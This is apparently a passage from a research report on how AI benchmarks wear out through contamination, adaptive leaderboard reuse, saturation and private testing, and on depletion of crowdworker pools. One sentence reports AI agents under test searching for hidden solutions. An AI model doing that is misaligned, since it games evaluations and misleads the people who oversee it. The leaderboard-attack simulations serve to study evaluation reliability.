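| Coin-flip sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Vote on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Combining the information from all the scores produces large gains, while picking the luckiest answer sheet gains little, however many sheets there are. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that scored 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers, as a competition might. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

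### Why different developers' submissions add up

The formula depends on the total number of submissions, not on who made them. Suppose ten developers each submit ten of the coin-flip sheets. Working alone, each could reach only 53%. But if the sheets and their scores are public, anyone can combine all 100 and reach 60%. This is cumulative depletion, in which the little harm each developer does adds up to a lot.

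AI developers don't usually publish their models' answers to test questions, but anyone can run the test on a model with public weights, and developers describe their methods in papers. When a method raises one team's score, other teams copy it. Over the years, the methods that survive are those that did well on the same few thousand items, even if no team ran the test often.

Leaving the test alone for a year doesn't repair it, because everyone still knows the old scores, whereas a fish stock would grow. The damage isn't the same for everyone. A developer who used neither the leaderboard nor any method others had chosen by it would still get an unbiased score for a new model. But if that model's true accuracy is 58%, it will probably rank below the coin flips that scored 60%. One developer's use leaves less for others in the sense that it spoils the ranking they all rely on.

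### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Under their Ladder mechanism, the organisers publish a new score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set margin, and they round it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise they repeat the old best score.

This works because, with a margin of one percentage point, the best score can change only about 100 times between 0 and 100%, even if developers make a million submissions. All the other submissions get the same uninformative reply, so the tree of models a developer might build has far fewer branches. The coin-flip attack also becomes much less effective, because even with no margin, only about 5 of 100 random sheets would set a record, and about 10 of 10,000.

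Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of the order of

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

No method can achieve an error below √(log k / n), so the Ladder is close to optimal in how its error grows with the number of submissions. But because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for ordinary sampling error.

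They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few swaps among the top ten. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from the simulation and the proof.

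One weakness of the mechanism is that a developer gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the margin. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports that participants can still severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test is small. If organisers keep a separate ladder for each account, one person can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that keeping the error below ε then requires on the order of M/ε³ test items, ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of accounts. Much the same problem arises when separate developers share what they learn.

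Most AI leaderboards don't use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may behave as if the leaderboards did. If researchers only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn about as much as they would from the Ladder.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

That argument assumes there is one best model. Many AI leaderboards now report separate scores for mathematics, coding, safety or cost, and users weigh them differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi ask what happens to the Ladder's protection in that case.

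Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first model gets 10% of the items wrong on the first task and 90% on the second, the second model gets 40% wrong on both, and the third gets 90% wrong on the first task and 10% on the second. Each model is the best for some users. With a single ranking, most submissions fail to set a record and their developers learn nothing, but with many possible rankings, far more submissions are best at something.

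Allouah and Duchi consider a leaderboard where users can choose any weighting of the criteria and see the best score so far under that weighting. They ask how many test items it needs to keep those scores accurate, to a fixed tolerance, over k submissions. Even with the best possible way of reporting results, the number is of the order of

- log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed as submissions increase
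- √k, once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k

Going from a hundred submissions to a million triples log k but multiplies √k by a hundred. Between the log k and √k cases, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The √k figure already accounts for methods that protect the test by adding random noise to scores. A leaderboard that publishes exact scores can need even more items, in proportion to k, as the coin flips show.

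The proof relies on what Allouah and Duchi call frontier capacity, the largest number of models that could appear one after another, each beating all the earlier ones by a set margin under some weighting of the criteria. This number can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, so even a modest number of criteria can allow a very long sequence. An attacker can encode a question about the hidden items as a small change to each model's score. Because each model is the best under its weighting, the leaderboard has to report its score, which gives the attacker the answer. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard only names the winner.

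Restricting the comparisons greatly reduces the number of items needed. If users can see only the best result on each criterion separately, that number doesn't reach the √k level until there are about as many criteria as submissions. But then the leaderboard doesn't help someone who wants a model that is fairly good at everything.

### Attacks on four real leaderboards

Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They picked two models and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly splits the questions between the two models. Because the models' answers were already recorded, they could score the routers without running anything. They submitted the routers, used the feedback to pick out the promising ones, and combined those by majority vote into a final router.

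They divided the test items into a reused set, on which the attacker could get scores, and a held-out set for checking the result. One form of feedback gave a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other gave a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. In the table, the score gap is the largest difference at any point in a trial between the published best score and the best score on the held-out items. One trial in ten had a larger gap than the figure given. A false win means the final router ranked first among the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

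| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, overall score only | Score gap, task by task | False wins, overall score only | False wins, task by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61.2% | 100% |
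| Average | | 4.1 points | 8.4 points | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out items in any trial. The contrast between overall and task-by-task feedback was sharpest on HELM Lite. With overall scores only, hardly any router set a record, so the attacker got no useful feedback. With task-by-task feedback, about 13,000 of the roughly 32,800 routers received scores. Requiring a minimum margin reduces false wins but doesn't eliminate them. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut them to 8.4% with overall scores and to 66.8% with task scores. Larger margins can also hide real progress.

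These were deliberate, large-scale attacks, with 10 to 31 submissions for every reused item. Some of the fields were also small. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the final router competed against only seven real models. The theory treats all developers and users as a single opponent who makes the worst possible use of every score. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

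### Reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

Older benchmarks have held up much better than the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They drew new pictures from the same sources, repeated the original selection and labelling as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

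Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop could mean that the test had worn out because models had adapted to the old pictures, but it could also come from harder new pictures or from chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for only about one point. To test for adaptation, Recht and colleagues compared old models with recent ones. Recent models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old pictures, so they should have lost more, but they lost less. AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while one of the best models of 2018 dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet pictures and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures.

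The order of the models hardly changed either, so ten years of reuse had not distorted the ranking much. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the old accuracies by using only the easiest candidate pictures. The scores were a poor guide to accuracy on even very similar pictures, but that would have been true before any reuse.

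Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the hidden data during a contest and uses the other part only once, for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared scores on the two parts across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

There are exceptions. In a Higgs boson data contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the team leading the public ranking dropped to eighth in the final one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, uses the final rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

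### Why reuse did so little harm

Researchers have proposed two main explanations besides the habit of chasing only clear improvements. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that ImageNet models tend to get the same pictures right and wrong. Two models matched on 85% of pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if they made their mistakes independently. Testing a new model that behaves much like the old ones therefore adds little to what their scores already showed. Mania and colleagues calculate that, for models fixed in advance, this similarity lets the ImageNet test set evaluate about four times as many models with the same accuracy.

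Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that reusing a test causes less overfitting when each item has more possible answers. A wrong answer on a yes/no item reveals the right one, but ruling out one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels leaves 999. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions to a test of 50,000 pictures, while the coin-flip example gained 10 points with the same ratio of submissions to items. The ImageNet attack also took more skill, so a well-meaning researcher would be unlikely to carry it out by accident.

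These protections may be weaker for language models. Many of their tests offer four answers or fewer, or record only a pass or a fail. The tests are also often small. A model that solves 75% of 89 coding tasks has a typical sampling error of 4.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for the same score on ImageNet's 50,000 pictures. Five thousand submissions to ImageNet amount to one for every ten pictures, and a test of 89 tasks reaches that ratio after nine submissions.

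The image classifiers also learned from a training set that the organisers had separated from the test set, so the replications don't test for contamination. No rule required the habits that protected ImageNet. Researchers who wanted to publish a clear advance had little reason to chase a half-point gain that came from luck, but a company may have good reason to if ranking first helps it sell its model.

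If language models turn out to be as similar to one another as image classifiers were, their tests could also last longer than the theory suggests. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons developers relied on when they designed later models, then test those models on newly written items to see whether the gains were real.

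## Rationing, hiding and replacing evaluation sets

A test can become too easy even if contamination and adaptive reuse haven't worn it out. It is saturated when the best models answer nearly every item correctly, so their scores can't separate them or show how much more they could do. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for models in early 2024 and was becoming saturated about a year later, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

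Organisers have several ways to protect a test, and most of them do nothing about saturation.

| Rule | Contamination | Adaptive reuse | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the items | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Add marker strings | Reduces it if trainers cooperate | No effect | No effect |
| Limit submissions | Reduces it slightly | Slows it | No effect |
| Report less detail | No effect | Slows it | No effect |
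| Retire exposed items | Prevents most of it | Prevents most of it | Helps only if the replacements are harder |
| Keep adding new items | Reduces it | Reduces it | Helps only if the new items are harder |

### Hidden items and marker strings

Web crawlers can't collect items that organisers never publish. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) propose treating an item as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Many developers offer settings that switch off logging, but the evaluator still has to trust that the policy won't change and that everyone who handles the data follows it.

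Hiding the items also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key or repeating the evaluation. As a compromise, the FACTS Grounding leaderboard publishes half its test set. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. Evaluators also have to keep the solutions hidden from the models themselves. *OpenAI, Hugging Face Boost Security After AI Exploit* (2026) reports that agents under test have gone looking for them.

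Organisers who publish a test can add a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, to every file. Trainers can then search their data for the string and delete any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, includes such a string. The string is easy to add and also helps to detect contamination, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters must have trained on a document that contained it. But someone who copies a question into a blog post usually leaves out the string, and nothing forces a trainer to filter. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data.

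*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a question, each layer stores numbers for every word fragment, which the model uses to generate its answer. Organisers would publish these numbers from one widely used model instead of the words, and developers would convert them for use in their own models. Training requires the words, so models could not learn the questions even if a crawler collected the numbers.

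The scheme fails if anyone can recover the words. In a standard model, the values the first layer stores for each word fragment depend only on that fragment and its position. Anyone with the model's weights could compute these values for the whole vocabulary and use them to look up the text, so organisers would have to disguise the values without making the model's answers worse.

### Limits on submissions and feedback

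A submission limit slows adaptive reuse, but it would have to be very strict to guard against the worst case. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, the coin-flip attack gains two points after about four submissions and five points after about 25. Ten developers sharing 25 submissions would get two or three each for the life of the test. The ImageNet evidence suggests that ordinary submissions do far less harm than an attack, so a cap that strict would usually leave a good test underused.

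Kaggle typically allows each team a few submissions a day. Such limits are easy to enforce when the organiser does the scoring, although a team may open extra accounts. They are useless once the answers are public, because developers can then score their models themselves.

Reporting less detail works in a similar way. In the attacks by Allouah and Duchi, publishing only overall scores about halved the rate of false wins compared with publishing scores for each task. But a developer then can't see which kinds of question its model gets wrong, and a hospital choosing a model can't look up the medical score.

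### How human exams ration a question bank

Providers of computerised exams for people have had to ration questions from a shared bank for decades. In an adaptive exam, the software estimates a person's ability after each answer and picks the question that would reveal most about someone at that level. Without limits on reuse, it keeps choosing the same few questions, which test takers remember and pass on. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to sit the computerised GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They memorised so many questions that the exam's owner, the Educational Testing Service, briefly suspended the computerised version.

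The usual remedy is called item-exposure control. A method that Bradford Sympson and Rebecca Hetter developed for US military entrance tests in 1985 sets a cap, r, on the share of test takers who may see any one question. The designers first simulate many exams and record the share Sᵢ in which the software selects question i. If Sᵢ is above r, the software will from then on use the question with probability

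r / Sᵢ

each time it selects it, and otherwise move on to the next best question. Suppose the cap is 20% and the software would choose a certain question for half of all test takers. It then uses that question only 40% of the time, so 20% of people see it. Holding one question back makes others come up more often, so the designers repeat the simulation until every question is at or below the cap.

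The cap also determines how large the bank must be. If each person answers L questions from a bank of N, the average question reaches L/N of the test takers, so a cap of r requires N to be at least L/r. A 30-question exam with a 20% cap needs a bank of at least 150 questions. The exam also has to be slightly longer for the same accuracy, because when the cap rules out the best question, the second-best provides a little less information about the person.

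People who answer different questions can still receive comparable scores, because exam boards estimate each question's difficulty in advance. In the simplest model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function also used in reward models. Boards estimate b for new questions by including them, unscored, in live exams, and can then retire old questions without changing what a score means.

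An AI benchmark could also give each model a random tenth of a large bank. But a person forgets most of an exam, whereas a developer can record every question it receives. If one developer tests t versions of a model and keeps all the questions, the share of the bank it has seen is

1 − 0.9ᵗ

That comes to 41% after five versions, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty, so rationing delays the loss of the bank but can't prevent it. Estimating difficulty is also harder for AI tests, because exam boards can collect answers from hundreds or thousands of people, while a benchmark may have only a few dozen models, many of which could make similar mistakes.

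### Secret questions and public methods

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability.

They take the SAT, the US college admissions exam, as a precedent. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests every company's face recognition software on the same hidden images and publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST has no product to sell, and it runs the software on its own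 computers, so the images never reach the companies.

Truong and colleagues see more of a problem at Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Scale uses unpublished questions written by experts and blocks models that may have seen them. But it also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the test questions, Scale's customers will score better without anyone having cheated, and outsiders can't check for this overlap because they can't see the questions. At the other extreme, Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all its prompts, model answers and scoring scripts, which makes it easy to audit but also easy to train on.

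Secrecy can also lead developers to prepare more broadly. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied employers who don't tell workers which parts of a job will determine their pay. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across the whole job. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this idea to AI. They prove that if an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, a developer may have no reason to improve at anything else that users need. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up.

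A single task gives a very noisy score, however. The variance of the average over k tasks is about σ²/k, where σ is the spread of scores between tasks, so a reliable leaderboard needs a large k. But every task used also tells the developer more about the evaluator's list. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and the paper proves an upper limit on the resulting harm that grows in proportion to

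kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks that matter. With N at 1,000, ten rounds of ten tasks bring this limit to 9% of its maximum. Ten rounds of 50 tasks would more than halve the noise but raise the limit to 33%. Drawing new examples of the same tasks doesn't help, because the developer is learning what kinds of task to expect. In this model the evaluator has to keep finding tasks that users need and the test has missed.

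This complicates the proposal to publish a benchmark's design. METR publishes short descriptions of the tasks it uses to measure how long AI agents can work unaided. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 samples fall in one influential range of task lengths, and that many of the candidate tasks are hacking exercises or machine-learning jobs. A developer could pay a data vendor for similar material without seeing any of the hidden items. The author doesn't accuse anyone of doing this. To limit it, evaluators would have to describe the ability they measure without listing the tasks, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test measures that ability.

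### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets its questions from the public. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings. New prompts arrive constantly, so memorising old ones should help a model less than it does on a fixed test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the largest companies had other advantages. Some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 this way before releasing Llama 4. The paper also found that Arena showed some companies' models to visitors much more often than others' and retired some models without saying so. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data from Arena's comparisons, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit groups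 such as Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI.

The researchers trained models on a fixed budget while varying the proportion of Arena data. A moderate amount produced an estimated relative gain of 112% on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, but little improvement on other tasks. They consider their estimate conservative because large companies probably have far more of this data than the researchers did.

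Some of them also had a stake in the result. They had entered their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that Arena seemed to show it less often than companies' closed models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes them as saying that they raised this with Arena in November 2024 and believe it helped prompt the policy Arena published that December promising consistent sampling.

Arena rejected the main conclusions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more models. It also disputes an example in which the same model scored 1069 and 1054, arguing that the margins of error overlap. In a separate statement reported by The Decoder, Arena defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that people like best.

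The point about margins of error doesn't address the complaint about private variants, because a developer who can pick the best of many scores benefits from that noise. Suppose each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, close to the smaller margin in Arena's example. The best score among 27 equally good variants will then be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of matchups rather than 50%. Real variants also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, which would increase the advantage.

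Arena has changed some of its rules. According to Willison (2025), Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please voters. Arena added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies. Under rules last updated in April 2026, it treats a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove much of the benefit of a lucky result. A developer must also keep a launched model available for at least 30 days or lose its place on the leaderboard.

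Developers may still test several variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that Arena shares their results privately with the developer, who may withdraw a variant before voting finishes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for limiting the number of private variants and publishing their scores.

There is a good case for such a limit because votes are subtractable. Arena now collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before its rating settles, so 27 variants could use about 27,000 votes that visitors might have cast on other developers' models. Arena can enforce a quota because it can count variants and votes and refuse entry.

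### Fresh items and timed competitions

New questions are the most direct protection against contamination. According to Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. LiveBench takes questions from recent news and research papers, and keeps its newest questions private. But replacing questions regularly makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, and many fields have no steady supply of new material. Exam boards' methods could make these comparisons easier if enough models answered some of the same questions.

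Sculley and colleagues prefer to test many models on new items at the same time, so that none can learn from another's exposure and the organisers can publish everything afterwards. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. In the Konwinski Prize, the organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that people reported in the meantime. Kaggle can also run entries on isolated computers without a network connection, so the hidden items never leave its control.

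Testing models together also makes it affordable to retire items after a single use. If organisers give a $100,000 test to 100 models before discarding it, each evaluation costs $1,000 instead of the $100,000 it would cost to test one model. But a developer that releases a model the following month has to wait for the next round, and nobody can rerun the previous round on equal terms.

Isolated testing also requires a developer to hand over its model. Companies that keep their weights secret may refuse, especially if a competitor owns the platform. Google owns Kaggle, where Sculley and all the co-authors worked on the paper. They acknowledge that secrecy often fails. In a contest to find signals from extraterrestrials, for instance, the organisers left file timestamps that gave away the answers.

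### What new tests cost

GPQA cost about $100,000, a figure that *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says shocked many academics in 2024. Tests of AI agents now cost far more. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so it needs people to do the tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. These tests also take so long to produce that models may saturate them before they are finished.

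In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, METR would have to make tasks eight times as long each year to keep them difficult, and its bill for human testers would grow just as fast if it kept timing the same number of tasks. METR could save money by estimating how long a task would take instead of timing people, and its update includes tasks with estimated times, but the results then depend on the quality of the estimates.

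AI can't yet take over the work of designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may still be useful for routine work such as rewording questions or checking answers.

Some test material is expensive because other buyers want it too. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. The flaws also lose their value as secrets once a developer logs them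 or a software company fixes them.

One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. This would be cheaper, but a test made of flaws the model had already found would be a poor measure of what else it could do.

### Whether to ration old tests or pay for new ones

Suppose contamination would ruin a test after six months and models would outgrow it after twelve. Perfect secrecy would double the test's useful life, but neither secrecy nor rationing could extend it beyond twelve months. The faster models improve, the less time rationing can add. ImageNet remained useful through a decade of heavy use because models took that long to approach its limits, while GPQA lasted about a year.

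For tests of the most capable models, funding new and harder items helps more than limiting the use of old ones. The strongest argument against this is cost. If a comparable test costs eight times as much a year later, evaluators may soon be unable to replace the items they lose, which makes protecting each one more valuable. Limits also help more with tests of abilities that improve slowly, because those tests may stay difficult for years.

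A sensible funder would pay both to protect tests and to write new ones. Most of the money should go to new tests, if enough specialists can be found to write them. Hiding the items and testing many models at once are cheap compared with a million-dollar set of tasks, and they are easiest to arrange before anyone has seen the tasks. A strict submission quota on an old public test would do little to protect it, since its questions are already in circulation.

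## Human preference data and the people who supply it

Sharing a preference dataset doesn't make it less useful, as it can with a public test, so shortages can only arise among the people who make new judgements. Developers compete for these people's time and may also be using up their fresh reactions, because a person can see a type of question for the first time only once. Unlike an hour of work, a fresh reaction can be saved for later, since someone who hasn't seen a type of question this month can still see it for the first time next month.

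Vendors of AI training data publish little about their workers, so the best measurements of such workers come from academic psychology. In the early 2010s many psychologists stopped testing students and began recruiting through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Hundreds of laboratories soon drew on the same workers without knowing what other laboratories were asking them.

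### Counting a pool that nobody can list

Amazon says that more than 500,000 workers have registered on Mechanical Turk, but not how many are active. Ecologists have the same problem with fish in a murky pond, and they solve it with a method called capture–recapture. Suppose they catch five fish, tag them and put them back. The next day they catch four, and one has a tag. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, then probably a quarter of the pond does too, so the five tagged fish imply a total of 20. In general,

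N = M × C / R

where M is the number tagged, C is the size of the second catch and R is the number of tagged fish in it.

The same formula works for people. In 2015 two researchers each posted a large survey on Mechanical Turk at about the same time. One reached 9,950 workers, the other reached 3,014, and 1,839 people took both. That gives an estimated total of 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers.

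The formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to take a survey. Suppose a pool has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 are very active and have an 80% chance of taking any given survey, while the other 800 have a 10% chance. Each of two surveys will reach about 240 people, and about 136 will take both. The formula then gives 424 workers, less than half the true number, because many of the same active workers take both surveys. The estimate is closer to the number of people a survey is likely to reach than to the number in the pool.

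### About 7,300 workers for each laboratory

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of the method in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (2015). They used the records of seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, which covered 114,460 completed sessions by 33,408 people between January 2012 and March 2015. Their model allowed for workers joining and leaving the pool, and estimated its size separately for each quarter.

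An average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter. The seven laboratories together could reach only about 11,800, because they were mostly recruiting the same people. Of the workers in the records, 36% had taken part in studies for more than one laboratory.

About 74% of workers stayed from one quarter to the next. The time for half of them to leave is therefore

3 months × ln(0.5) / ln(0.74) ≈ 7 months

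About 1,900 new workers replaced those who left each quarter. A laboratory that needed 1,000 new people for every study would run out after seven studies, and could then run about two a quarter.

Better-paid tasks didn't draw on a larger pool of workers. Stewart and colleagues estimated the pool at 8,400 for the worst-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the best-paid. Tasks posted in larger batches, with more places open at once, did draw on a larger pool, with estimates of 3,400 workers for the smallest batches and 11,400 for the largest. Both results would fit if the most active workers watch for good tasks and take them before others see them. But the laboratories also differed in other ways, and nobody varied pay or batch size experimentally.

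### How earlier studies change later answers

Repeated participation can change people's answers. *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* (Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) collects the evidence. The typical worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month. Experienced workers scored better on a well-known reasoning quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, but not on new questions with the same logic, so they had learned the quiz rather than how to reason. In games about sharing money, workers' first instincts shifted over time from cooperation towards the selfish choice, which is optimal in game theory. When researchers repeated 12 experiments with people who had already taken part in them, the effects were smaller, especially if little time had passed.

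In many standard experiments on memory and attention, people got faster or more accurate with practice, but the differences between experimental groups remained.

Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci call this a possible tragedy of the commons, since one laboratory's study can spoil workers for another's. A simple model shows how the damage adds up. Suppose k laboratories use the same procedure, each reaches a random 10% of the pool every quarter, and 26% of workers leave and are replaced. Let x be the share who have never met the procedure at the start of a quarter. The laboratories all miss a fraction 0.9ᵏ of these people, 74% of whom stay, and the newcomers add 0.26. The share settles at

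x = 0.26 / (1 − 0.74 × 0.9ᵏ)

| Laboratories using the procedure | Workers who have never met it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 29% |

One laboratory using the procedure does little harm, but if ten use it, only about a third of the workers in the pool will not have encountered it. The pool recovers as experienced workers leave and new ones arrive. Because the rate of recovery doesn't depend on how many fresh workers remain, the pool is more like an aquifer than a fish stock. If every laboratory dropped the procedure, the number of workers who had encountered it would halve in about seven months.

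It isn't clear how far this applies to AI developers. A psychologist usually wants people who have never seen the experiment, while a developer may prefer annotators who have learned its guidelines. A lawyer who has marked 500 model-written contracts is probably better at marking them than one who has marked five. Fresh reactions matter more when the developer wants to know how ordinary users will respond, but the psychology experiments don't show how quickly people lose those reactions when they compare chatbot answers.

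### A pool of 250,000

*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) rejects the idea that researchers had overused Mechanical Turk. The study used records from TurkPrime, a service that helps researchers run studies on the site, to count workers instead of estimating their number. At least 250,810 people had completed a task through TurkPrime. Between 15,000 and 30,000 workers in the United States were active in any month, and about 4,700 new ones joined each month.

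The figures of 250,000 and 7,300 conflict less than they appear to, because the larger is the total number of people who appeared over several years and the smaller is the number one laboratory could reach in three months. Stewart's seven laboratories saw 33,408 different people over three years but could reach only about 11,800 at a time. The monthly figure is a fairer comparison, and even by that measure at least twice as many people were working as an average laboratory could reach.

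Robinson and colleagues also found that the busiest 5.7% of workers completed 42% of the tasks. They attributed much of this to researchers, most of whom accepted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating. This rule excluded the workers with the freshest reactions, the roughly 35% who had done fewer than 100 tasks. In two experiments, they recruited workers with fewer than 50 completed tasks and concluded that the data were about as good as those from a standard sample.

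Some of the researchers worked for the company behind TurkPrime, which earns money when more studies are run on Mechanical Turk. Their count is still hard to dismiss because it is a minimum. Both sides agree that a small group does most of the work. If recruiters' filters cause much of the scarcity, changing those filters would help more than limiting the total number of studies.

### Answers written by AI

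Since then, it has become easy for workers to ask a chatbot instead of giving their own judgement. This pollutes the pool rather than depleting it, because there are as many workers as before but a buyer can't tell which answers came from people. A developer that pays for human preference data may therefore unknowingly train on another model's judgements.

Estimates of how often online workers use language models to answer for them vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may only have been translating the question. The main study blocked copying and added tests for bots, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Even so, a few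 participants who had passed every test gave identical nonsensical answers. The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a language model after being asked not to.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers checked each flagged case by hand. About 9% had submitted answers that they could not have typed themselves. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so screening for poor work wouldn't have caught them. The paper estimates that cheating at this level can shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the number of participants needed by up to 30%. The smaller effect accounts for most of that increase,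 because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, and 1/0.9² is 1.23.

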